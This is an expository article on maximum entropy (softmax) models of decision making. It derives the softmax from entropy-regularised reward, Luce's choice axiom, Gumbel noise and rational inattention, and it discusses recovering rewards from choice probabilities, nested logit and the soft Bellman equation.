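# Maximum entropy models of decision making and the equivalence between action probabilities and reward functions

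## What is a maximum entropy model of choice?

A maximum entropy model of choice is a rule for converting the values of an agent's options into the probabilities that the agent picks them. Each option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value, so better options are more likely and none is impossible. Physicists call this formula the Boltzmann distribution, economists call it the logit model, and machine learning researchers mostly call it softmax. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes it as the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards. It is also used to model human behaviour and to train language models on human preferences.

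The formula computes probabilities from values, and it can be reversed by taking logarithms of the probabilities to get values back. Some information is lost in the reversal, and anyone who hopes to infer what an agent wants from what it does needs to know which information that is. A single choice among a few options shows how this works.

### Reward, entropy and temperature

Suppose an agent is in some situation, or *state*, and can take one of three *actions*, A, B or C. A *reward function* gives a number to each action in each state, and higher numbers are better. Here A earns 2, B earns 1 and C earns 0. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. This example has only one state, so the policy is three numbers, p(A), p(B) and p(C), that sum to one.

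An agent that cared only about reward would take A every time. The maximum entropy model adds a second term. The *entropy* of a policy is the average of minus the log-probability of whatever the agent picks:

H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

The sum runs over the actions, the logarithm is natural, and an action with probability zero contributes nothing. An agent that always takes A has entropy 0. An agent that picks evenly among the three actions has entropy log 3, about 1.10, which is the maximum for three actions. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) gives the general bounds as 0 and the logarithm of the number of options. It also notes that entropy is strictly concave, which means a blend of two different policies has more entropy than the average of their entropies.

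The agent in the model chooses the policy that maximises

expected reward + α × entropy

where α, the *temperature*, is a positive number. It works as an exchange rate. An agent with α = 1 will give up as much as one unit of expected reward for one more unit of entropy.

### Deriving the softmax

This is an ordinary constrained maximisation, and *Beyond Imitation* (2025), a paper on recovering rewards from demonstrations, works through it with Lagrange multipliers. Attach a multiplier μ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, differentiate with respect to p(a), and set the result to zero:

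r(a) − α(1 + log p(a)) + μ = 0

Only two terms here differ from one action to the next, r(a) and α log p(a). So log p(a) must equal r(a)/α plus a constant that all the actions share. Exponentiate, pick the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and the result is the *softmax*:

p(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(r(b)/α)

The best policy gives every action a probability above zero, so the constraint that probabilities cannot be negative does not affect the solution. The slope of the entropy becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. Moving a small enough amount of probability onto an action that has none therefore always gains more in entropy than it loses in reward, however bad the action is. Strict concavity rules out a second maximum.

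*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which concerns the training of language models, reaches the same formula without calculus, and its route is the more informative one. It uses the *KL divergence*, the average log-ratio between two distributions:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. Now let q be the softmax. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives r(a) = α log q(a) + α log Z, and substituting that into the agent's objective gives, for any policy p at all:

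expected reward + α × entropy = α log Z − α × KL(p‖q)

The first term on the right does not depend on p, so the agent does best by choosing p = q, which makes the divergence zero. Any other policy falls short of this maximum by exactly α times its divergence from the softmax q.

The maximum, α log Z, is the *log-sum-exp* of the rewards. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the identity the Gibbs variational principle. With rewards 2, 1 and 0 and α = 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The expected reward is 1.58 and the entropy is 0.83, which add up to 2.41, the logarithm of 11.11. An agent that always took A would score 2, which is 0.41 less, and one that chose evenly would score 1 + 1.10 = 2.10, which is 0.31 less.

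The log-sum-exp behaves like a smoothed version of the maximum. It is at least as large as the largest reward and exceeds it by at most α times the logarithm of the number of options, so here it lies between 2 and 3.10. Pitis points out that if the reward of one action rises slightly, the log-sum-exp rises by that amount times the action's probability under the policy. A small increase in B's reward therefore raises the log-sum-exp by about a quarter of that increase, whereas it would not change the ordinary maximum.

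Changing the temperature while keeping the same three rewards gives:

| α | p(A) | p(B) | p(C) | Expected reward | Entropy | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 1.99 | 0.04 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 1.85 | 0.44 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.58 | 0.83 | 2.41 |
| 10 | 0.367 | 0.332 | 0.301 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 12.02 |

When the temperature α is near zero, the agent almost always takes the best action, splitting its choices evenly if several tie for best. At high temperatures, the rewards hardly affect its choices. Expected reward falls as α rises, and Pitis proves that raising the temperature can never increase it. In the last row, where α = 10, the log-sum-exp is 12.02, but nearly all of that is entropy bonus, so it is a very poor guide to how much reward the agent collects.

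### Jaynes's route to the same formula

The other derivation starts from an observer with incomplete information and does not assume an agent that values entropy. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that someone with partial information should adopt the highest-entropy probability distribution that fits it, because any other choice would assume something the person does not know. *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, a commentary from the Santa Fe Institute's press, credits him with showing that the entropy of thermodynamics and the entropy of information theory follow from the same logic, so that statistical mechanics becomes a kind of inference. Jaynes (1968) applied the principle to decision theory in *Prior Probabilities*, as one step towards making the choice of priors less arbitrary.

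His best-known illustration is a die, and Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* presents the version from his 1962 lectures at Brandeis University. Someone tosses a die many times and reports only that the average number of spots was 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next toss. A die that shows only fours and fives, equally often, would fit the report, but the report does not rule out a six. The maximum entropy probabilities rise from about 0.054 for a one to 0.347 for a six. Each face is about 1.45 times as likely as the face with one fewer spot, so the probabilities grow exponentially with the number of spots, the same form as before.

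The same reasoning applies with rewards in place of spots. Suppose an observer knows only that the three actions earn 2, 1 and 0 and that the agent averages 1.58. The agent might take A 79 per cent of the time and C the rest, which gives an entropy of 0.52, or A 57.5 per cent of the time and B the rest, which gives 0.68. The softmax at α = 1 has the same average reward and an entropy of 0.83, the highest of any policy with that average. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, treat the general case, in which the observer knows the averages of several quantities. Each average has its own multiplier, and the solution is the exponential of the quantities weighted by those multipliers. When reward is the only quantity, the multiplier is 1/α.

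One derivation starts with the temperature and obtains the average reward, while in the other an observer works backwards from the average reward to the temperature. For the rewards 2, 1 and 0, every average strictly between 1 and 2 matches exactly one positive temperature. An average of exactly 1 means that the agent chooses each option with equal probability, which corresponds to infinite temperature. An average below 1 would need a negative α, which describes an agent that favours its worse options. If the number of spots is the reward, Jaynes's die has a temperature of about 2.7.

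### Whose entropy is it?

These derivations suggest quite different pictures of the agent. In one, the agent values entropy and gives up reward to get it. In the other, entropy measures the observer's ignorance, and the agent may not be random at all.

Pitis defends a form of the first reading. Under standard expected utility theory, the value of a lottery is the weighted average of its outcomes, so an agent that ends up with A, B and C in the proportions above should value its situation at 1.58. The model assigns it a value of 2.41, and Pitis justifies the extra 0.83 by distinguishing chance from choice. The plain average is right when the environment determines the outcome, but an agent that chooses the outcome keeps the ability to do otherwise, and the entropy bonus is the value of that ability.

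The bonus also keeps the agent from preferring fewer options. With only A and B available, the softmax agent has an expected reward of 1.73. Adding C lowers this to 1.58, because the agent now sometimes takes C. If it judged its situation by expected reward alone, it would prefer to have C removed. The log-sum-exp, which includes the bonus, rises from 2.31 to 2.41. This seems to support the reading, although Pitis concedes that his argument assumes that choosing has value and does not explain where that value comes from.

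Economists have long used a version of the second reading. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) contrasts an agent that earns an explicit reward for entropy with the agent in discrete choice models, who sees a private random shock to the value of each option and picks the option that is best after the shocks. If the shocks follow a type 1 extreme value (Gumbel) distribution, the agent's choices will follow softmax probabilities from the viewpoint of an observer who cannot see the shocks. Shocks of unit scale correspond to α = 1.

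Dai and Du collect several more motivations for the entropy term, including exploration, robustness to noise and smoother optimisation. All of them lead to the same formula, so the probabilities in a single choice cannot show which reading is right. It might help to offer the agent a sure reward of 2.2 in place of the three-way choice. An agent that values entropy should lean towards keeping the choice, which is worth 2.41 to it. An agent that cares only about reward and chooses randomly by mistake should lean towards the sure reward, since the three actions can never earn it more than 2. However, an agent whose private shocks are real benefits would also value the three-way choice at its log-sum-exp, up to a constant, even if it did not care about entropy for its own sake. It is therefore probably safer to assume that an agent values entropy than to infer this from its behaviour.

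### From probabilities back to rewards

The return trip needs none of this interpretation. Take the logarithm of the softmax for two actions and subtract. Z is the same for both, so it cancels:

r(a) − r(b) = α × [log p(a) − log p(b)]

In the example, the log-probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Consecutive values differ by 1, as the rewards do.

The overall level of the rewards can't be recovered from the probabilities. Adding 5 to each reward, which makes them 7, 6 and 5, multiplies every exponential and Z by the same factor, about 148, so the probabilities don't change. The log-sum-exp rises to 7.41, but someone who observes only the choices can't see it. Also, because the three probabilities must sum to one, only two of them are free, which is too few to determine three rewards.

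For a fixed temperature α, policies that give every action a positive probability therefore correspond one-to-one with families of reward functions whose members differ only by a constant. It is often convenient to pick the member r(a) = α log p(a), for which the log-sum-exp of r/α is zero.

The temperature α is also unknown. Rewards of 4, 2 and 0 at α = 2 produce the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0 at α = 1. Pitis observes that choices reveal only the scale of the rewards relative to the temperature, and concludes that claims about the "right" temperature are meaningless until someone fixes the reward scale. An observer who does not know α can still learn that A's reward exceeds B's by as much as B's exceeds C's, but not how large either gap is.

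Inverting the model with α log p(a) gives a reward function for any positive probabilities, even those of a person who decides by rolling a loaded die. One set of probabilities therefore cannot be evidence that the model is true. The model becomes testable when the same rewards have to predict choices in other conditions, such as after someone adds or removes an option. Whether the exponential form should hold in those conditions is a question about the axioms behind it.

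The rewards of rarely chosen actions are hard to estimate from observed choices. Someone who watches 1,000 choices in the example will see C about 90 times, and can estimate the reward gap between A and C with a standard error of about 0.11, which is small compared with the gap of 2. If C had earned −5, it would appear less than once in 1,000 choices on average, and the observer would learn little more than that C's reward is low. If an action never appears, its estimated log-probability is minus infinity, which no finite reward can produce.

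### Starting from a reference policy

Plain entropy pulls the agent towards choosing evenly. Often there is a more sensible default, such as an old habit or, in the training of a language model, the model as it was before the training. A *reference policy* p₀ plays this role, and the agent pays a penalty for departing from it. It maximises

expected reward − α × KL(p‖p₀)

The argument without calculus carries over almost word for word, and the solution, which both Pitis and Dai and Du give, is

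p(a) = p₀(a) exp(r(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(b) exp(r(b)/α)

The reward now reweights the reference. Take rewards 2, 1 and 0 at α = 1 once more, with a reference policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The resulting policy has probabilities of about 0.343, 0.379 and 0.278. B is now the most likely action, although A earns more, because A started from so far behind. An observer who took the plain logarithms would conclude that B is slightly better than A. The correct inversion compares each probability with its reference:

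r(a) = α log(p(a)/p₀(a)) + α log Z

This correctly puts A one unit above B and B one unit above C. The last term is the same for every action, so the absolute level of the rewards is still unknown.

Rewarding plain entropy is the special case in which the reference p₀ is uniform. With n options and p₀(a) = 1/n for each, KL(p‖p₀) equals log n minus the entropy of p. Penalising the divergence and rewarding the entropy then differ only by the constant α log n, which does not change which policy is best. In the three-option example this constant is 1.10, so switching from the entropy reward to the divergence penalty lowers the agent's best attainable score from 2.41 to 1.31 and leaves its probabilities the same.

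So the "plain" version has a reference policy too, though it is unstated. This matters more when the options form a continuum, such as the angles of a robot's joint, because a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates is uneven in another. Pitis therefore treats the reference policy as an extra modelling choice in that case. A reference policy can also exclude actions. If p₀(a) is zero, p(a) is zero for any finite reward.

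An observer who does not know the reference policy has a harder problem than one who does not know the temperature, because the policy with reference p₀ and reward r is identical to a plain softmax with reward r(a) + α log p₀(a). A strong habit and a strong preference can therefore produce the same behaviour, and repeated observations of the same choice cannot distinguish them.

If the temperature and the reference policy are known, the action probabilities in a single choice determine the differences between the actions' rewards, but not their absolute levels. When an action also determines which choices the agent will face next, the exponent contains the action's reward plus the expected value of everything it leads to, so the log-probabilities give differences in that total.

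## Why should choice probabilities be exponential in reward?

An observer can test the exponential form only by comparing choices from several *menus*, or sets of available options. The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the form from an assumption about menus. Other theorists reached the same formula by starting from random noise, rules of inference or the effort of thinking.

### Luce's choice axiom

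In his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*, Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on the other options available. Economists now call this *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). Suppose a diner orders soup twice as often as salad when those are the only starters. If the kitchen adds a pie, she may order both less often, but she should still order soup twice as often as salad.

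When all probabilities are positive, IIA holds exactly when each option has a fixed weight w(a) and the agent picks it with probability w(a) / Σ w(b). To derive the weights from IIA, we can use the choice probabilities in the menu that contains every option. Under IIA, the odds between any two options are the same in every smaller menu, and these odds determine the probabilities.

IIA does not imply that choice probabilities are exponential in a reward measured separately, such as points in a game. Any positive weight is the exponential of its logarithm, so we can always define "value" as the logarithm and say that choice is exponential in value. But a player who chooses options in proportion to their points, taking a 2-point option twice as often as a 1-point option, also satisfies IIA.

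Pitis therefore uses a stronger version, in which the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their rewards. The proportional player violates this version, because adding 5 points to both options leaves the difference at 1 but changes the odds from 2:1 to 7:6. The stronger version is reasonable if rewards have no natural zero, as in expected utility theory.

The exponential now follows from a step that Luce also used. Write ψ(d) for the odds of one option over another that earns d less. In a menu with A, B and C, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, so

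ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂)

This is Cauchy's multiplicative equation. If a gap of 1 gives odds of k, a gap of 2 must give k², a gap of one half must give √k, and so on for every fraction. Pitis also assumes that better options are always more likely, so ψ increases with d, and its values at the fractions determine its values everywhere else. Therefore ψ(d) = kᵈ for every d. Writing k as exp(1/α) gives the softmax with temperature α, and the axioms allow any positive α.

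The argument needs at least three options. With only two, IIA requires only that the odds of B over A be the inverse of the odds of A over B, and many curves satisfy this. For example, a softmax agent with α = 1 chooses the better of two options with probability 0.731 when their rewards differ by 1, and 0.881 when they differ by 2. The *probit*, which uses the normal curve, gives 0.891 for a difference of 2 if it is set to match the softmax at 1. Both are consistent with IIA if the agent never sees more than two options at once. Pitis points out that people who rate the outputs of language models typically compare them in pairs, so IIA alone does not imply the exponential form in that setting.

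### Gumbel noise

The economists' derivation, in which independent Gumbel shocks to the options' values produce softmax probabilities, goes back to unpublished work by Holman and Marley.

To see why, picture the choice as a race between alarm clocks. If ε is a standard Gumbel shock, exp(−ε) is distributed like the waiting time for an event that is equally likely at every moment. Picking the option with the highest r(a)/α + ε is then the same as picking the option whose clock rings first, where option a's clock has rate exp(r(a)/α). The probability that a clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax. Adding another clock doesn't change the relative rates of the others, so IIA holds.

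*The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) shows that only Gumbel noise produces a model equivalent to Luce's axiom for choices among three options, although other distributions also work for choices between pairs. Yellott also derived the Gumbel from a weaker condition than IIA, which he called invariance under uniform expansion. Under this condition, if a host offers two cups each of tea, coffee and milk instead of one cup each, the share of guests who take tea should stay the same.

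The economist Daniel McFadden developed the model as a statistical method in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), and later reviewed it alongside other models of choice in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976). The model still depends on the assumed shape of the noise, and Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, object that this assumption has no clear economic or psychological justification. Pitis suggests a possible justification. The largest of many independent random draws often has a roughly Gumbel distribution, so an agent that repeatedly takes the maximum of noisy estimates might end up with Gumbel errors. He adds that a full argument would have to justify the noise model and show how the noise passes from one decision to the next.

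### Rules of inference and costs of thinking

Jaynes told an observer to adopt the highest-entropy distribution that fits the facts. In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson justified using entropy as the measure of spread with axioms for consistent inference. The axioms require that an observer who can reach a conclusion in two ways should get the same answer from both. For example, it should not matter whether she analyses two unrelated systems together or separately, or whether she considers a subset of the possibilities alone or as part of the whole. The requirement about subsets resembles IIA. Pitis reports that these axioms single out the KL divergence from the observer's prior as the quantity to minimise, which is the same as maximising entropy when the prior is uniform. The axioms justify the form of the inference, but the observer must still assume that the average reward is the only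 relevant fact about the agent.

In a 2013 paper, Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun use the KL divergence to measure the information processing an agent needs to depart from a default policy. The agent maximizes expected reward minus a penalty proportional to this divergence, which gives the softmax with a reference policy. The derivation depends on the form of the penalty, so it will persuade only someone who already accepts that thinking should be penalized this way.

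Matějka and McKay give a fuller account of such a cost. Their agent knows how likely each combination of rewards is, but not the actual rewards, and can investigate in any way it likes before choosing. Investigating costs α per unit of expected reduction in uncertainty, measured by entropy. They motivate this with an agent that asks yes-or-no questions at a fixed cost each, since the total cost is proportional to the expected number of questions. The agent's best strategy is again the softmax with a reference policy p₀, but the same optimisation now determines p₀. Here p₀(a) is the probability that the agent picks a, averaged over all the rewards it considered possible. If the agent cannot tell the options apart before investigating, p₀ is uniform and the plain softmax follows. The softmax form depends on the entropy measure. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and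 colleagues, 2020) shows that with other information costs, and for a given prior, such an agent can reproduce any random utility model with additive shocks.

Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, work in the opposite direction, from behaviour to the cost. Their agent maximises

Σ [r(a) p(a) − c(p(a))]

where c is a convex function, the cost of giving an option that much probability. They call this *additive perturbed utility*. The cost α p log p gives the entropy bonus. Given choices from a rich enough collection of menus, they prove that IIA holds only for this cost, apart from added terms that never affect behaviour. Anyone who accepts the additive form and IIA therefore has to accept Shannon entropy, the measure defined in the first section.

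Fudenberg and colleagues also suggest why an agent might have such a cost. An agent that is unsure of its own tastes could spread its choices as a hedge, as though an opponent would lower the payoff of whatever it picked most. Different costs for the opponent produce different functions c, so hedging alone is not a reason to prefer entropy.

### From IIA to the entropy bonus

Luce's axiom concerns only the choice probabilities, so an agent could choose by softmax and still judge its situation by expected reward, with no bonus. Pitis tries to derive the bonus as well, and the obstacle is the independence axiom of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory.

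Under the independence axiom, an agent that prefers lottery A to lottery B must also prefer a mixture of A and a third lottery C to a mixture of B and C in the same proportions. The value of a lottery is therefore the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes, so it can't include an entropy bonus.

Pitis removes the conflict by applying the axiom only to lotteries over what he calls *base prospects*, complete plans in which the agent never randomises and all the chance comes from the environment. Ordinary expected utility theory holds for these plans but leaves open what a situation is worth when the agent itself will choose at random, so Pitis can add other conditions there. He describes restricting the axiom in this way as his central modelling choice, and it is also the natural one to dispute. Someone who thinks the agent's own randomness should count the same as the environment's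 would object that he avoids violating the axiom only by assuming it doesn't apply to the agent's randomness.

Four conditions govern the agent's own choices. The first two, the strengthened IIA and the rule that better options are more likely to be chosen, were already used to derive the softmax. The third is that improving an option never lowers the menu's value. The fourth, *Value IIA*, is new. It requires an option's probability to depend only on how much value the menu would lose without it, regardless of what else the menu contains.

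The running example satisfies it. Removing C lowers the menu's value from 2.41 to 2.31, a loss of 0.094. Removing A instead lowers it to 1.31, a loss of 1.094. In both cases the removed option's probability equals 1 − exp(−loss/α), which gives 0.090 for C and 0.665 for A.

To show that nothing else works, Pitis writes f(p) for the loss from removing an option that the agent picks with probability p. A menu with a single option is worth that option's reward. The value of a menu with a and b is therefore r(a) + f(p(b)), and it is also r(b) + f(p(a)). Since the softmax already ties the difference in rewards to the odds,

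f(p) − f(1 − p) = α log[p / (1 − p)]

This does not settle f, because one could add any function that takes the same value at p and 1 − p. A third option closes the gap. Starting from a alone, the agent can gain b and then c, or c and then b, and the menu must end up with the same value:

f(p(b)/(1 − p(c))) + f(p(c)) = f(p(c)/(1 − p(b))) + f(p(b))

The fractions appear because, under IIA, removing c scales up the other probabilities by 1/(1 − p(c)).

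The function f(p) = −α log(1 − p) solves both equations. Suppose there were another solution, and let h be the difference between the two. Pitis shows that h is continuous, takes the same value at p and 1 − p, and is zero at p = 0. If h had a positive maximum at some p₀, the three-option equation would imply that h reaches the same maximum at the smaller probability p₀(1 − p₀), and, by repetition, at probabilities approaching zero. This is impossible because h is continuous and zero at p = 0. The same argument rules out a negative minimum.

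A menu containing only a has value r(a). Adding the gains from each further option gives a total value of r(a) − α log p(a), which is 2 + 0.41 = 2.41 for option A in the example. This total is the log-sum-exp, which equals expected reward plus α times entropy.

### How strong is Value IIA?

Pitis calls Value IIA a strong assumption and says that the result depends heavily on it. He defends it by arguing that, under ordinary IIA, removing either of two equally probable options has the same effect on the agent's remaining choices, so it should also have the same effect on value.

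An agent that chooses by softmax but values a set of options at its expected reward violates the condition. If the options are all equally good, removing one does not change that value, whether the removed option was one of two, with probability 0.5, or one of ten, with probability 0.1.

Less obviously, a penalty for departing from a uniform reference policy also breaks it. This penalty differs from the entropy bonus by α log n, which changes with the number of options, n. The penalised agent's best score is 1.62 with A and B, and adding C lowers it to 1.31, although the choice probabilities follow the softmax in both cases. Pitis notes the same failure in *mellowmax*, a rule that uses the mean of the exponentials where the log-sum-exp uses the sum. Two agents can therefore behave identically in every menu and still disagree about whether a larger menu is better.

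Pitis offers two substitutes for Value IIA. The first requires that a small rise in an option's reward raise the menu's value by that amount times the option's probability. The second is the additive form that Fudenberg and colleagues use. Given his remaining assumptions, all three conditions lead to the same result, so a reader may pick whichever seems most natural. I don't think this makes the entropy bonus inevitable, and Pitis says that the theorem replaces the question "why softmax and the entropy bonus?" with "why Policy and Value IIA?". He applies IIA separately in each state and leaves open whether the odds between two whole trajectories should be independent of the other trajectories available.

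### Buses and paraphrases

The standard objection to IIA comes from the economist Gérard Debreu, who reviewed Luce's book in 1960. A traveller is indifferent between a train and a red bus and takes each half of the time. The operator then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one, and the traveller does not care about colour. Under IIA the odds between the train and the red bus stay even, so the traveller now takes the train and each bus a third of the time. It would be more natural for the traveller to keep taking the train half of the time and to split the other half between the two buses.

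The blue bus has its own independent clock, as though the traveller's feelings about the two buses were unrelated. The entropy bonus has a similar fault, because at α = 1 the second bus raises the value of the menu by log 3 − log 2, about 0.41, although it gives the traveller nothing new.

Pitis gives a version in which a language model must choose among eleven equally good answers. Ten are paraphrases of one another and the eleventh means something different. The softmax gives each answer a probability of one eleventh, so the paraphrases together get about 91 per cent and the distinct answer gets 9 per cent. The probability of expressing a given meaning therefore depends on how many ways it can be phrased, which has no bearing on how good the answer is.

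IIA can also fail without any duplicates. *Thompson sampling* is a method of exploration in which the agent draws a guess for each option's value from its beliefs and takes the option with the highest guess. In an example from Pitis, option a is worth 2 or 5 and option b is worth 0 or 4, with each value equally likely and the draws independent. The agent picks a three times as often as b. Adding an option that is certainly worth 3 reduces the odds to 2 to 1, because the agent picks the new option only when it draws 2 for a and 0 for b, and it used to pick a in that case.

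So IIA is a reasonable design rule when the options are separate and unrelated. An engineer can then add or remove actions without changing the relative preferences among the rest. Pitis suggests testing for IIA by fixing two actions and checking whether their log odds change when the other actions do.

### Repairing the softmax for similar options

One fix is to let the noise be correlated across options. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, call IIA "quite unrealistic" in many situations and propose a probit model in which similar options can share part of their noise. They acknowledge that the softmax is attractive because it is easy to compute, and most of that convenience is lost when the noise is correlated.

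*Nested logit*, which McFadden published in 1978, keeps the exponentials. The modeller sorts the options into groups, or nests. Within a nest, the agent chooses by softmax at temperature α₁. Each nest has a value equal to the log-sum-exp of its members at that temperature, and the agent chooses between nests by softmax at temperature α₂. If the two temperatures are equal, this is the ordinary softmax. If α₁ is lower than α₂, similar options take probability mainly from each other.

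For the eleven answers, put the ten paraphrases in one nest and the distinct answer in another. The odds of the paraphrases together against the distinct answer are then 10 raised to the power α₁/α₂:

| α₁/α₂ | Odds | Paraphrases together | Distinct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 1.26 to 1 | 56% | 44% |
| near 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |

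The drawback is that someone has to decide which options belong together and set a temperature for each nest. Similar options also don't always fall into separate groups, since one answer may share its wording with a second and its conclusion with a third.

Recovering rewards also becomes harder. In the second row, each paraphrase has a probability of 7.6 per cent and the distinct answer has 24 per cent. An observer who assumed a plain softmax at temperature α₂ would conclude that the distinct answer's reward was higher by 1.15 α₂, although all eleven answers are equally good. The observer has to know the nests to recover the rewards correctly.

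A reference policy could also produce the even split, by giving the distinct answer a weight of one half and each paraphrase one twentieth. But if nine of the paraphrases are then removed, the last one gets only 9 per cent against the equally good distinct answer, so the weights have to change with the available answers to keep the split even.

In the model of Matějka and McKay, the default probabilities change when a duplicate option is added, because the agent derives them from its beliefs. An agent that knows two buses are duplicates treats them as one option, so the train is still chosen half the time. Matějka and McKay also consider cases between full duplication and independence. Suppose the train is worth 0.5 and each bus is equally likely to be fast, and worth 1, or slow, and worth 0. If the buses always have the same speed, together they get half of the probability. If one is always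 fast when the other is slow, one bus is certain to be better than the train, so the agent puts its effort into learning which one and never takes the train.

This flexibility can produce behaviour that no random utility model allows. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 in an unlikely state of the world and nothing otherwise, while a safe option always gives 0.5. If the state is unlikely enough, the agent does not investigate and always takes the safe option. Now add a third option that gives a large reward in the likely state and an equally large loss in the unlikely one. It becomes worth finding out which state holds, and an agent that discovers the unlikely state does best to take the first option. Adding the third option has raised the first option's probability from zero. An observer who saw only the choices might think that the first option's reward had increased, when only the agent's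 information had changed.

### Other ways to reward randomness

Shannon entropy is one of many *regularisers*, terms that a modeller adds to expected reward to influence how the agent spreads its choices. Pitis cites a 2019 result by Matthieu Geist and colleagues that any convex regulariser gives a valid soft Bellman equation, the recursion that an agent uses to plan over several steps. An agent can therefore plan with any convex regulariser, so the ability to plan is not a reason to prefer entropy over the others.

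The best-known alternatives belong to the Tsallis family:

H_q(p) = (1 − Σ p(a)^q) / (q − 1)

As q approaches 1, this becomes Shannon entropy. At q = 2 it is 1 − Σ p(a)², and the resulting choice rule is *sparsemax*. A sparsemax agent gives each option with reward above a threshold τ a probability of (r(a) − τ)/(2α), which is linear in reward, and never takes the other options. The threshold is set so that the probabilities sum to one. Excluding low-reward options can be an advantage when there are thousands of them, since a softmax agent gives every one some probability.

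The cost is IIA. Keep A at 2 and B at 1, set α = 1, and let the reward of C rise:

| Reward of C | Softmax p(A), p(B), p(C) | Softmax odds, A to B | Sparsemax p(A), p(B), p(C) | Sparsemax odds, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 2.72 | 0.750, 0.250, 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 2.72 | 0.667, 0.167, 0.167 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.507, 0.186, 0.307 | 2.72 | 0.583, 0.083, 0.333 | 7 |
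| 2 | 0.422, 0.155, 0.422 | 2.72 | 0.500, 0, 0.500 | B never chosen |

Pitis ran a broader version of this comparison. He fixed two rewards at 1 and 0, drew the others at random from between −3 and 3, 500 times, and measured how much the log-odds between the two actions with fixed rewards varied. Within the Tsallis family, only Shannon entropy gave no variation.

Other costs move the odds in the opposite direction. Fudenberg and colleagues consider the cost −log p, under which an agent becomes less selective as the number of options grows. If one option is worth 1 and the only alternative is worth 0, the odds of choosing the better option are 1.62 to 1. With ten alternatives worth 0, the odds of choosing the better option over any one of them fall to 1.10 to 1. This cost might suit an agent with limited attention, which can compare two options carefully but not eleven.

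Luce's approach can sometimes accommodate zero probabilities. In *Extended Luce Rules*, Horan observes that real data almost always include options that nobody chooses, and connects recent models of such data to a less familiar theorem in Luce's book. But zeros lose information needed to recover rewards. In the first row of the table, C's reward could be anything up to 0.5 without changing the sparsemax probabilities.

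Even where every probability is positive, the recovered rewards depend on the regulariser. If the regulariser sums a penalty c(p) over the options, the reward of each option is the slope of c at its probability, plus a constant that all the options share. Suppose options A, B and C have probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With the entropy penalty, the reward gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C. With the quadratic penalty behind sparsemax, the first gap is about 2.7 times the second, and with the penalty −log p, the second is about 2.7 times the first. Changing the temperature scales both gaps equally, so it cannot remove this disagreement. An observer can at least test the entropy penalty by varying the menu, because it implies that the odds between any two options stay fixed when other options are added or removed.

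## How does the equivalence work when one decision leads to another?

When an action also affects which situations the agent will face next, the softmax uses the action's total expected value instead of its reward. That total depends on the agent's later choices, which also follow a softmax, so the calculation is recursive.

### The soft Bellman equation

The usual setting for such problems is a *Markov decision process*. *Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent with One-Step TD Updates* (2026) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for each action in each state, the probability P(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a *discount factor* γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

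A policy π(a|s) now contains a set of probabilities for every state. The agent chooses it to maximise the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ) + α × entropy of π in state sₜ]

Suppose we already know V(s′), the best score the agent can achieve from each state s′ onwards, with entropy included. Taking action a in state s is then worth

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

What remains is the single choice from the first section, with Q in place of the reward. The agent maximises expected Q plus α times entropy, so the earlier derivation gives

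V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

Substituting the formula for V into the formula for Q gives the *soft Bellman equation*, in which Q is the only unknown. It is the ordinary Bellman equation with the maximum replaced by a log-sum-exp. John Rust's 1987 econometric model, described in a later section, is also based on the soft version.

Taking the logarithm of the policy gives

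α log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the *soft advantage* of the action. It is never positive, because V is at least as large as the best Q. Under the policy, the soft advantage averages to −α times the entropy, whereas an ordinary advantage averages to zero because it compares an action with the policy's average action.

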